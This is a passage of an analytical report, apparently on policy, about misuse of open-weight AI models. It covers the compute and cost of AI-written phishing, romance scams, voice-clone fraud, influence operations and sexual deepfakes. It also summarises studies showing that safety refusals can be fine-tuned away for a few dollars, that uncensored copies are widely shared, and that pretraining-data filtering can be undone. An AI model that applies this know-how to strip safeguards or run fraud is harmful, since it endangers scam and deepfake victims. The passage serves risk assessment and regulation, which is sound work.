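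Small models are probably also weaker in practice than on tests. Epoch AI considers them more likely than large ones to be optimised for particular benchmarks, and warns that their real lag may therefore be somewhat longer. Training a model on thousands of exercises that resemble a test can raise its score much more than its general ability. Small models also have less room to store facts, so one may do well on standard exam questions and still know little about an obscure subject. Home users run quantized versions that perform slightly worse, while published scores often come from versions stored more precisely. Small models were a year behind in LM Arena votes but only about seven months behind on the tests, which is consistent with these weaknesses, although people also vote for style.

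Large open models have a similar problem. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic built around it.

How much these weaknesses hinder a misuser depends on the task. A small model may lose track several hours into an unsupervised programming job. It is much less likely to fail at writing a 200-word email, which the sender can read before sending.

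## Phishing, fraud and influence operations

Most phishing, online fraud and influence operations rely on short messages, so they are the clearest cases of misuse that needs only a running model. Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving up a password, and spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. An influence operation is a covert campaign to shift public opinion, usually through fake accounts.

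These messages take very little computation. If a model with 30 billion parameters writes a million messages of 500 tokens each, the formula for inference gives:

- 10^6 × 500 × 2 × (3 × 10^10) = 3 × 10^19 FLOP

This is about 300,000 times below the EU's threshold for training compute. A leading 2024 chip could do the work in about a day if it ran as efficiently as in training. Researching the recipients takes more compute than writing to them. If the model also read 20,000 tokens about each person, roughly five web pages, the total would rise to about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, still 8,000 times below the threshold.

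### Which parts of a scam AI takes over

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how scammers divide their work, drawing on interviews with 145 insiders and 5 victims of romance-baiting. In this scam, someone befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Crime syndicates run these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, and most of the insiders interviewed were low-level workers, mainly survivors of trafficking.

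In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff looked for targets and kept up the conversations. They worked from scripts, which makes their jobs easy to automate, according to the paper. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to draft replies to messages they pasted in from victims, to polish their tone, and to translate their own messages into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian. Many operations also used face-swapping software for short video calls. Fewer were testing AI-written opening messages or having one worker use AI to chat with several victims at once.

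Nobody described a scam that a model ran from start to finish. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model by the token. The syndicates also kept the last stage, in which the victim hands over large sums, for their most experienced people, since a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

A scam also needs things that a language model cannot write. The syndicates buy identities for their social media profiles, typically for $70 to $100. They buy fake trading websites, which one worker had heard cost a little over $200. They also need protection from the local authorities and ways to launder the money.

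The same division of labour applies to phone scams that use voice cloning. A fraudster collects recordings of someone from social media, has a model imitate the voice, and sends that person's relatives a distressed message asking for money. Some schemes fine-tune the audio model on the recordings, but Puri notes that others skip this step and so need only inference. In one experiment Puri cites, people recognised speech from small open models as computer-generated only about 60% of the time. It is unclear how common the fraud is. The security company McAfee found in 2023 that a quarter of the American adults it surveyed had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. One victim may have many acquaintances, so the share of actual victims must be much lower.

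### The computing power behind four campaigns

Puri's simulation, which showed that ten old V100 chips would be enough for any of the campaigns studied, is the most detailed estimate of the hardware such misuse takes. It covers four campaigns:

| Campaign | Model for the simulation | What the AI has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing | Fraud against the network company Ubiquiti in 2015, which cost it over $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 emails in 15 to 30 days |
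| Disinformation | The "Brexit botnet", 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets in two weeks | 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |
| Voice-cloning fraud | The scams in McAfee's survey | Spoken replies within one or two seconds |
| Sexual deepfakes | DeepNude, an app of 2019 | 75,000 to 150,000 images in 50 to 100 days |

Puri ran small open models for text, images and speech on a V100 chip and used a profiler, a program that records a chip's activity, to count the arithmetic operations and the data moving in and out of memory. Puri repeated this with longer texts, larger images and longer recordings to work out how much arithmetic and data movement each piece of content needed. Adding these up for all the content in a campaign and dividing by the time available gave the speed a chip would need.

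Puri repeated the calculation many times, picking random values from a plausible range for uncertain details such as the length of an email and the size of the model (2 to 30 billion parameters). Puri also raised the upper estimates tenfold, in case the attacker used a reasoning model or had the AI research the targets, and lowered the lower estimates tenfold to allow for more efficient software.

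For every campaign, much of the range of estimates was within the capacity of a single V100 or Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip that was also free of US export controls. The highest estimates exceeded one chip's capacity, but most of the campaigns are easy to split among several chips.

Text campaigns need little computing power. A 30-billion-parameter model performs roughly 6 × 10^17 operations to write 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each. Spread over 15 days, that is less than 500 billion operations a second, about 3% of what a V100 can do. A live phone call is harder because the reply has to come almost at once. At 16 bits per weight, the same model reads 60 gigabytes from memory for each token, or 1.8 terabytes for a 30-token reply, which takes a V100 about two seconds. To reply faster, a fraudster would have to use a smaller or compressed model, or several chips.

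The simulation covers only content generation. In the phishing case, Puri assumes that the attacker already controls the company email accounts that send the messages. Puri also assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough, partly because open models of about this size have overtaken Claude 3.5 on LM Arena, and Claude 3.5 had written phishing emails as effective as those of human experts. But a model can win votes in a chat comparison without being good at deceiving people, so experiments on real recipients are better evidence.

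### Experiments with phishing emails

In 2023 AI was still worse at phishing than experts. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails people had designed using a set of rules for making a message credible. Recipients clicked on the link in 30–44% of GPT-4's emails and 69–79% of the human ones.

A year later, the gap had apparently closed. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that searched the web for a person, wrote a profile, composed an email and sent it. They recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who expected marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. The click rate was 12% for an email adapted from ordinary spam, 54% for one written by human experts, 54% for the fully automated emails and 56% for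 AI emails that a person had checked and improved. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. Their journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates.

This result is weaker evidence of parity than it looks. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on a rate of 54% is roughly 20 percentage points either way. The experiment also compared AI emails tailored to each person with a single, fairly general email that the experts wrote for their whole group. That comparison may be realistic, since few criminals have time to research every target, but it does not show that the AI wrote as well as an expert with the same information.

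Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on the 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular security training. Given only an email address, their system searched the web, summarised what it found and wrote a personal email. It used only open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all running on one data-centre chip. For comparison, a senior security researcher wrote 100 personal emails, with five minutes to research and two minutes to write each one. The other employees got one of two generic emails.

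| Experiment | Recipients | Generic emails | AI-written emails | Expert human emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 112 | 19–28% | 30–44% | 69–79% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

The rates in different rows are not comparable. The university had warned its staff to expect a phishing exercise, which probably lowered the number of clicks. The researchers also exempted their emails from the spam filter, but this may not have raised the number much, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when they tested it.

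Personalization by AI nearly doubled the click rate among people with public information online. Generic emails to this group got 32 clicks from 547 deliveries (5.9%), and personal emails got 330 from 3,177 (10.4%). Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization nearly triples the rate, but their comparison includes people without public information, who could get only generic emails and clicked on them less often. The smaller increase is still a big gain for about three cents an email. The system took 45 seconds per person, against seven minutes for the human expert.

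The human expert did more than twice as well with the same information, so a better model might well get more clicks. In a small trial with volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models had. But more information did not help the small models. People with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the personal emails, compared with 12.7% for those with the shortest. Given more material, the models paraphrased more and used fewer concrete details.

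*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 180 American workers about phishing emails that GPT-4o had written to them. The emails had four levels of personal detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague's name and a shared project. Each additional level made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised the odds of people saying they would click by 28%. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake, so the survey measured how plausible the emails seemed, not what people would do at work.

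Czybik's team fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model that wrote the emails, because small open models often produced badly structured ones. Spear phishing still requires only a running model, because Heiding's tool worked with unmodified models, and an attacker could use a larger open model instead of adapting a small one.

### Long conversations and political persuasion

Romance-baiting takes weeks of conversation, so Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could sustain a long conversation. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed to be human. One was human, and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which delayed its replies and made typing mistakes. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners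 persuaded 18% (about four). The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

The sample is tiny, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice. Still, the AI did about as well as an ordinary worker, which is enough to be useful to a syndicate. The researchers also ran romance-baiting conversations through three commercial safety filters, and none flagged anything. Each friendly message is harmless by itself, so this kind of fraud is hard for a provider to detect even on its own servers.

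The data on political persuasion is much better. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average effect was 9.4 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. After a month, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

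The study compared several ways to make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, with different post-training by OpenAI | 3.5 |
| A reward model that selects replies, for open models | 2.3 |
| Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations | 0.3, not statistically significant |
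| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Judging by these figures, a control on frontier training would do little to limit persuasion. Someone who could not get a model trained with ten times more compute would miss out on 1.6 points, and could gain more than that by changing the instructions. An earlier study led by Hackenburg, which Puri cites, also found that single written messages from open models with only 7 billion parameters were about as persuasive as those from many larger models. The later experiments ended in May 2025, however, and today's strongest models may not follow the trend.

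Fine-tuning increased persuasion through the reward model, a copy of GPT-4o that the researchers fine-tuned on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model chose the best. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, at least as large as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

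Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems. That may be true, but their own system needed more than a laptop, because a much larger model selected the small model's output. It also depended on tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions the researchers had measured before and after. Few propagandists have such data. Fine-tuning can help an influence operation, but it isn't necessary.

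Personal information nearly doubled the clicks in the German phishing experiment but hardly mattered for political persuasion. A phishing email has to look like something the recipient expects, and the right project name helps with that. In political arguments, the models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. But when GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

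### What providers and the FBI report

The misuse that AI companies report finding on their own services is consistent with the experiments. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps. The misusers worked with Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, none used the more powerful Fable or Mythos models. Stronger safeguards on those two models may be the reason, but the misusers evidently managed with the less powerful ones.

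AI is also starting to do more of the work of phishing than writing the emails, as one of Anthropic's cases shows. A Russian espionage group had Claude research and register web domains, set up the servers for its phishing emails, send the emails and watch for victims. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. Phishing was the first step in intrusions that stole data from governments and drone manufacturers.

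According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), people who misuse AI typically combine it with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models for different steps. OpenAI (2025) disrupted more than 40 networks in the 20 or so months to October 2025, and repeatedly found people adding AI to their existing methods.

We cannot tell from AI providers' reports how common the misuse is, because each provider sees only its own customers and chooses which cases to publish. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) mentions that a Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally run Chinese open-weight models, whose users never appear in these reports.

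The FBI began to count AI-related fraud separately in its report for 2025. It received 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Losses from all internet crime were nearly $21 billion. The scammers used AI to make fake profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and videos of public figures or relatives.

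Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about 7% of the $8.6 billion lost to all investment scams. The FBI acknowledges that its AI figures may be too low. The interviews with scam workers suggest that they are far too low, because romance-baiting usually ends in a fake investment and every insider asked about AI reported using ChatGPT daily. Victims cannot tell whether a person or an AI wrote a fluent message, so their reports can miss the use of AI.

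The figures don't measure uplift, though, because some of the victims would have lost their money to a human scammer anyway. Business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate colleagues or suppliers to redirect payments, cost $3 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). It was already costing companies such as Ubiquiti millions in 2015, long before language models could write a decent email.

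### Whether text was ever the obstacle

Sceptics argue that influence operations have never been short of text. Governments can hire people to write posts, but they lack an audience that sees the posts and trusts the accounts behind them. If the sceptics are right, cheap AI text adds little to these operations.

The audience data in OpenAI's June 2026 report support this. OpenAI had banned two groups of accounts, both probably from China. One produced comments and comic strips that blamed AI data centres for high electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Fake accounts posted the results on X. OpenAI found no meaningful spread for the first campaign. Most of the posts it identified from the second got little or no visible engagement, and it put that campaign in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks operations by how far they spread.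 The operators had thought hard about how to find an audience, and one of their internal reports discussed how to build credible personas on Facebook, reach people through groups and advertisements, and keep backup accounts in case the platform closed the first ones.

Two campaigns are a small sample, and successful operations may go unnoticed. Likes and reposts are also a crude measure of influence, because people can change their minds without clicking on anything. But the evidence that influence operations work is often no better. Puri writes that the Brexit botnet is thought to have influenced the referendum, but the number of tweets doesn't measure how many voters read them or changed their minds.

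Hackenburg's experiments show that AI can change opinions once it has someone's attention. But the researchers paid their participants, and they doubt that many people would choose to discuss politics at length with an AI outside a survey. A propagandist would first have to find willing listeners. One way to seem trustworthy is to speak through an institution. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community.

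The objection is much weaker for fraud. A phishing email needs no followers because it goes straight to someone's inbox, and it can impersonate an employer or bank that the person already trusts. In romance-baiting, the scammer earns trust through conversation, which AI does well. Getting the money out and laundering it remains difficult, so banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can still stop a fraud after the messages have persuaded the victim.

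## Fine-tuning an existing model for misuse

Most fraudsters and propagandists can use an existing model unchanged. Others have to modify the model first, because it refuses their requests, lacks specialist knowledge or skill, or can't imitate a particular person or style closely enough. Fine-tuning can help with each. Removing refusals takes little data and adds no knowledge to the model. Teaching it a specialist subject takes more data, and someone has to know the subject well enough to choose the training material. Imitating a person requires samples of them, such as recordings for a cloned voice or, for many sexual deepfakes, photographs for tuning an image model.

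### What fine-tuning costs

The formula for training compute also works for fine-tuning. For a model with 30 billion parameters and 10 million tokens of new text, roughly the length of 75 novels, it gives:

- 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^7 = 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP

A leading 2024 chip could do this fine-tuning in about 75 minutes. Pretraining the model on 15 trillion tokens would have taken 1.5 million times as much compute.

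Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, assume that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $4 an hour. At that price, the run would cost about $6. The actual cost is higher because people run tests and make mistakes. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a harmless study that trained models to recognise unsafe requests, reports that the whole project, with its pilots, experiments and follow-up work, took 109 hours on rented gaming cards and cost $88.60.

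Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, because the software has to store several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which reduces the memory needed by training far fewer numbers. A model stores its weights in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Low-rank adaptation leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains a small add-on, the product of two thin matrices B and A. For an input x, the output is Wx + BAx. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, whereas B and A might have 40,000 each. For GPT-3, the method reduced the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory by a factor of three. It saves much less computation, because every example still has to pass through the whole model.

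People can combine the method with quantization. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reports that a model with 70 billion parameters then needs at least 35 gigabytes of memory. Two gaming graphics cards can provide that much. The finished add-on is a small file that others can download and attach to their own copy of the model.

### How cheaply refusals come off

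Anyone with a model's weights can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The 2023 study of Llama 2-Chat 70B did this with a single chip for less than $200. *Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that the chip time needed to remove a model's safeguards fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Part of the fall came from smaller models, since the estimates compare models with similar test scores, and by 2024 a model with 8 billion parameters could match an older one with 65 billion. By comparison, pretraining a model such as Llama 65B took more than 100 chip-years.

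Removing refusals also does little damage to a model's other abilities. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed refusals from gpt-oss, an open-weight model made by the company. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA.

WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise, but had become far more accessible and popular within a few months.

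Some open-weight models hardly need fine-tuning to be misused. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, a series of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with possible harmful uses, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Anyone who can run GLM-5.2 can therefore get it to attempt such tasks through inference alone.

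### Published copies

Where a model does refuse, a misuser can often download a copy that someone else has already altered. Hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 "uncensored" language models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. People posted 42 new ones in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. The uncensored models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 180 million in total. A few popular models account for much of this total, since even the tenth most popular had over 2.5 million downloads. One person can also download a model many times, and plenty of people want an uncensored model for fiction or research. The figures therefore show how easy these models are to get, but they are weak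 evidence of how many people misuse them. Hugging Face had marked 17% of them as unsuitable for all audiences, but models with this label stay online.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 project pages on the same site connected with the removal of safeguards. Of these, 3,471 offered original uncensored models and 8,164 offered compressed copies, which fit on cheaper computers. The paper also found 1,643 applications that include or recommend an uncensored model, or use one by default, so people who install them don't need to know what fine-tuning is.

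Misuse that depends only on removing refusals tends to become inference-only soon after a popular model comes out, because other people share versions with the refusals already removed. Fine-tuning remains necessary for longer when nobody else has a reason to prepare and share the altered model. For example, a fraudster who wants to imitate a particular private person may have to fine-tune a model themselves, as may a group that wants a model to learn its secret data.

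### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Removing refusals gives a misuser only the abilities a model already has. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tested how much capability a skilled attacker could add. They assumed the attacker had good technical knowledge and at least a million dollars for computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to train two models from gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss versions. They trained one to be as capable as possible in biology and the other in hacking.

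They compared the results with o3, a leading closed OpenAI model of the time. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats.

| | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the fine-tuning | Substantial gains on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused | A slight gain on professional-level puzzles, within the margin of error |
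| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three; about equal on tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | No better on any test |
| Absolute level | Better than experts on some written questions, worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols | No success in simulated networks without hints |
| Compared with other open models | Slightly better overall | Not tested |

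Removing refusals could do little to improve the hacking model because the original had never refused these tasks. Most of its failures came from poor general skills, such as managing time, using tools and sticking with promising approaches, and OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in such skills. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

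OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned models did not reach the High level in either field. That helped OpenAI decide to release the model.

The hacking result suggests that what an attacker can achieve through fine-tuning depends mostly on the original model, even with a large budget. If so, attacks that today's models cannot carry out are more likely to become possible through the next frontier model than through fine-tuning. But the test may understate what an attacker could achieve. The training data were fairly small, the tools around the model were simple, and nobody tried adding back the biological documents that OpenAI had removed before pretraining. The comparison with other open models leaned towards overstating the relative risk of gpt-oss, because Wallace and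 colleagues fine-tuned it but not its rivals.

The conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk is also specific to August 2025, and open models have improved a lot since. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually bring open models to the High level. Other developers may not test their models this way. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without publishing comparable tests.

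### Keeping knowledge out of the model

A developer can also try to prevent misuse by removing dangerous material from the pretraining data, as Moonshot did with material on cyberattacks for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Such a model has no hidden dangerous knowledge to uncover, so an attacker has to teach it that knowledge with new data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed documents related to biological threats, using a keyword list and in some cases a second program that judged each flagged document. The strictest filter removed 8–9% of the documents. The models trained on filtered data did much worse than the others on questions about potentially dangerous biology and about as well on unrelated subjects.

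The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on the subject removed from their training data for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Earlier safeguards of that kind had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

This still takes little compute in absolute terms. By the usual formula, training on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the model. Maiwald and colleagues put the price at about $50. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, and expect good data to be the greater obstacle. The research dataset and tests they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to make. Getting good data is a real obstacle for knowledge that only a few experts have, but a much smaller one for knowledge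 in published papers.

Filtering also does little to stop a model from using dangerous information that it can look up. The filtered models answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, though O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could find the passage without the model. None of the defences they tested, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with such text in the prompt. Filtering seems to work better on precise knowledge than on tendencies such as writing abusive text. The study used small models that had not been trained as assistants, and tested them only with multiple-choice questions and similar tests.

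The filter also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the biological data in several of the datasets for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and had no such reduction.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual words, rather than whole documents, from the training data. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Filtering by word also resisted fine-tuning ten times better than a leading method for erasing knowledge after training.

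In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) went further by repeatedly pushing the model away from medical text during pretraining. At about a billion parameters, a model trained with document filtering alone caught up with an unfiltered one after fine-tuning on 100,000 tokens of medical articles. With the added suppression, catching up took 2.1 million tokens. The ratio between the two grew with model size, from about 3 to 20. But fine-tuning a model of this size on 2.1 million tokens takes about half a minute on one leading chip, so a much larger ratio would be needed to deter anyone.

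Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested two of O'Brien's models and argue that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering. After a preparatory step that takes little compute, the filtered model learned the questions used in fine-tuning as well as the unfiltered one, and both answered 69% correctly. On new questions, the filtered model scored 45% without this step and 54% with it, compared with 60% for the unfiltered model. The step removed most of the difference, but the researchers ran each test only three times, and the results varied by about five points. They also stopped after 293 training steps, so we don't know how the two models would compare after 10,000. Their mathematical result is firmer. They constructed a simple model that contains none of the removed information and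 relearns it in a single step, which proves that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning.

Maiwald and colleagues also restored filtered biological models for at most about $80 each. Together, the studies suggest that filtering hinders people who cannot fine-tune a model or find suitable data. It gives little protection against a competent group that has the data, which can then publish the restored model for everyone else.

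### Whether training-compute rules reach fine-tuning

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the EU's one-third rule for people who modify an existing model. Modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute use a third of a legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

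The table compares these limits with the fine-tuning runs above. The prices are based on H100 chips at $4 an hour, running as efficiently as Maiwald and colleagues assumed.

| Fine-tuning run or EU limit | FLOP | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30-billion-parameter model, 10 million tokens | 1.8 × 10^18 | $6 |
| Longest attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* | 1.3 × 10^19 | $40 |
| Limit for an ordinary model of unknown training compute | 3.3 × 10^22 | $110,000 |
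| Limit for a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens | 9 × 10^23 | $3 million |
| Limit for a systemic-risk model of unknown training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | $11 million |
| Limit for Llama 3.1 405B | 1.3 × 10^25 | $42 million |

The first run would have to be 500,000 times larger to reach the limit for the same model. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights uses a share of the original compute equal to the number of new tokens divided by the number of original training tokens, so the modifier would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the limit. Even an attacker who spent a million dollars, the low end of the budget in OpenAI's study, would get about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the limit for the 30-billion-parameter model.

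The European Commission knows that the rule covers very little at present. In its guidelines, it describes the rule as mainly forward-looking and expects few modifications to meet it. It presents the high limit as a way to spare most companies that build on existing models.

The limit is only an indication, though, of whether a change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which is the guidelines' underlying test. Removing all the safeguards from a very capable model might do that for a few dollars, so the Commission could perhaps argue that whoever did it is a provider, even though they used very little compute. The guidelines also count uploading a model to a public site as placing it on the market, which would cover people who publish altered copies. But the guidelines are not binding, and enforcing them against anonymous uploaders would be hard. The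 EU's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

The American state laws count only a developer's own fine-tuning, which matters for companies close to the threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The $6 run used less than a fifty-millionth of that compute.

Training-compute rules are more likely to affect fine-tuning through the original developer. One reason the guidelines give for the one-third rule is that the provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications. This seems to imply that the provider's risk assessment should cover small ones, including the removal of safeguards. A developer could respond by running a test like OpenAI's, filtering more strictly, or keeping the weights private. It would have to do any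 of these before release, and developers whose models stay below the threshold have no duty to assess this risk.

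## Harassment and sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act without their consent. Making one used to require an expert or a model trained on pictures of the victim. By 2026, one photograph and an existing model were enough, so this misuse has largely moved from the fine-tuning class to the inference-only class.

Nearly all victims of sexual deepfakes are women and girls. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites surveys in which 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had experienced one. People could already fake such pictures in Photoshop, and the main change with AI is that it takes minutes and no skill.

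### From many photographs to one

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) begins its history in December 2017, when Reddit users used face-swapping software to make fake nude pictures of famous women. The early tools required a lot of technical skill and many pictures of the target.

DeepNude, an app released in 2019, turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. It had over 95,000 active users, according to Ding and colleagues, and did not work on men because its developer had trained it only on images of women. Puri notes that it was a variant of pix2pix, a small model for turning one kind of picture into another. One harmless version of pix2pix, which drew building fronts, took under two hours to train on a single gaming graphics card. DeepNude's users trained nothing, so their misuse was already inference-only, but the app could do only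 one thing and did it crudely. The developer withdrew it within days of the first press reports, but copies still circulate.

Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model released in 2022, could generate images of almost anything from a written description, but it could not reproduce a private person's likeness that way. People making deepfakes therefore fine-tuned it on photographs of their victim, usually by low-rank adaptation. Hawkins and colleagues found that this could take as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes on a consumer graphics card. In that time, such a card could perform at most about 3 × 10^17 operations, roughly one 30-millionth of the EU's threshold.

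Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 downloadable image-model variants on the sharing site Civitai that imitated real people. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded them, and by the end of 2024 they had been downloaded 14.9 million times, an average of about 5,300 downloads per account. Almost everyone who misused these models to imitate celebrities therefore already needed only to run an existing variant, while a private person was still fairly safe unless somebody fine-tuned a model on them.

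The researchers also sorted a smaller set of widely used models by hand. Of the 2,083 that imitated real people, 96% imitated women. Not all of these models were for sexual images. Uploaders labelled 14.5% of the larger collection "sexy" and well under 1% nude or explicit, but they had a reason to avoid such labels because the site prohibited sexual depictions of real people.

Newer image and video models accept a photograph as part of the request, so nobody has to fine-tune a model on the victim to reproduce their appearance. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied 41 days of posts from early 2026 on a board of the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others to make sexual fakes. They identified 24,105 fake images and videos, 55.8% of which showed people who were not celebrities. Open-weight models dominated, with the Stable Diffusion family accounting for 42.4%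 of the fully synthetic images and Alibaba's video model Wan for 66.5% of the videos.

Wan's developers say they filtered inappropriate material out of its training data, but other people can restore the model's ability to generate it by fine-tuning. The same fine-tuned copy works for every victim. Many people on the board asked someone else to make the images instead of running a model themselves. The most prolific producer posted 780 items.

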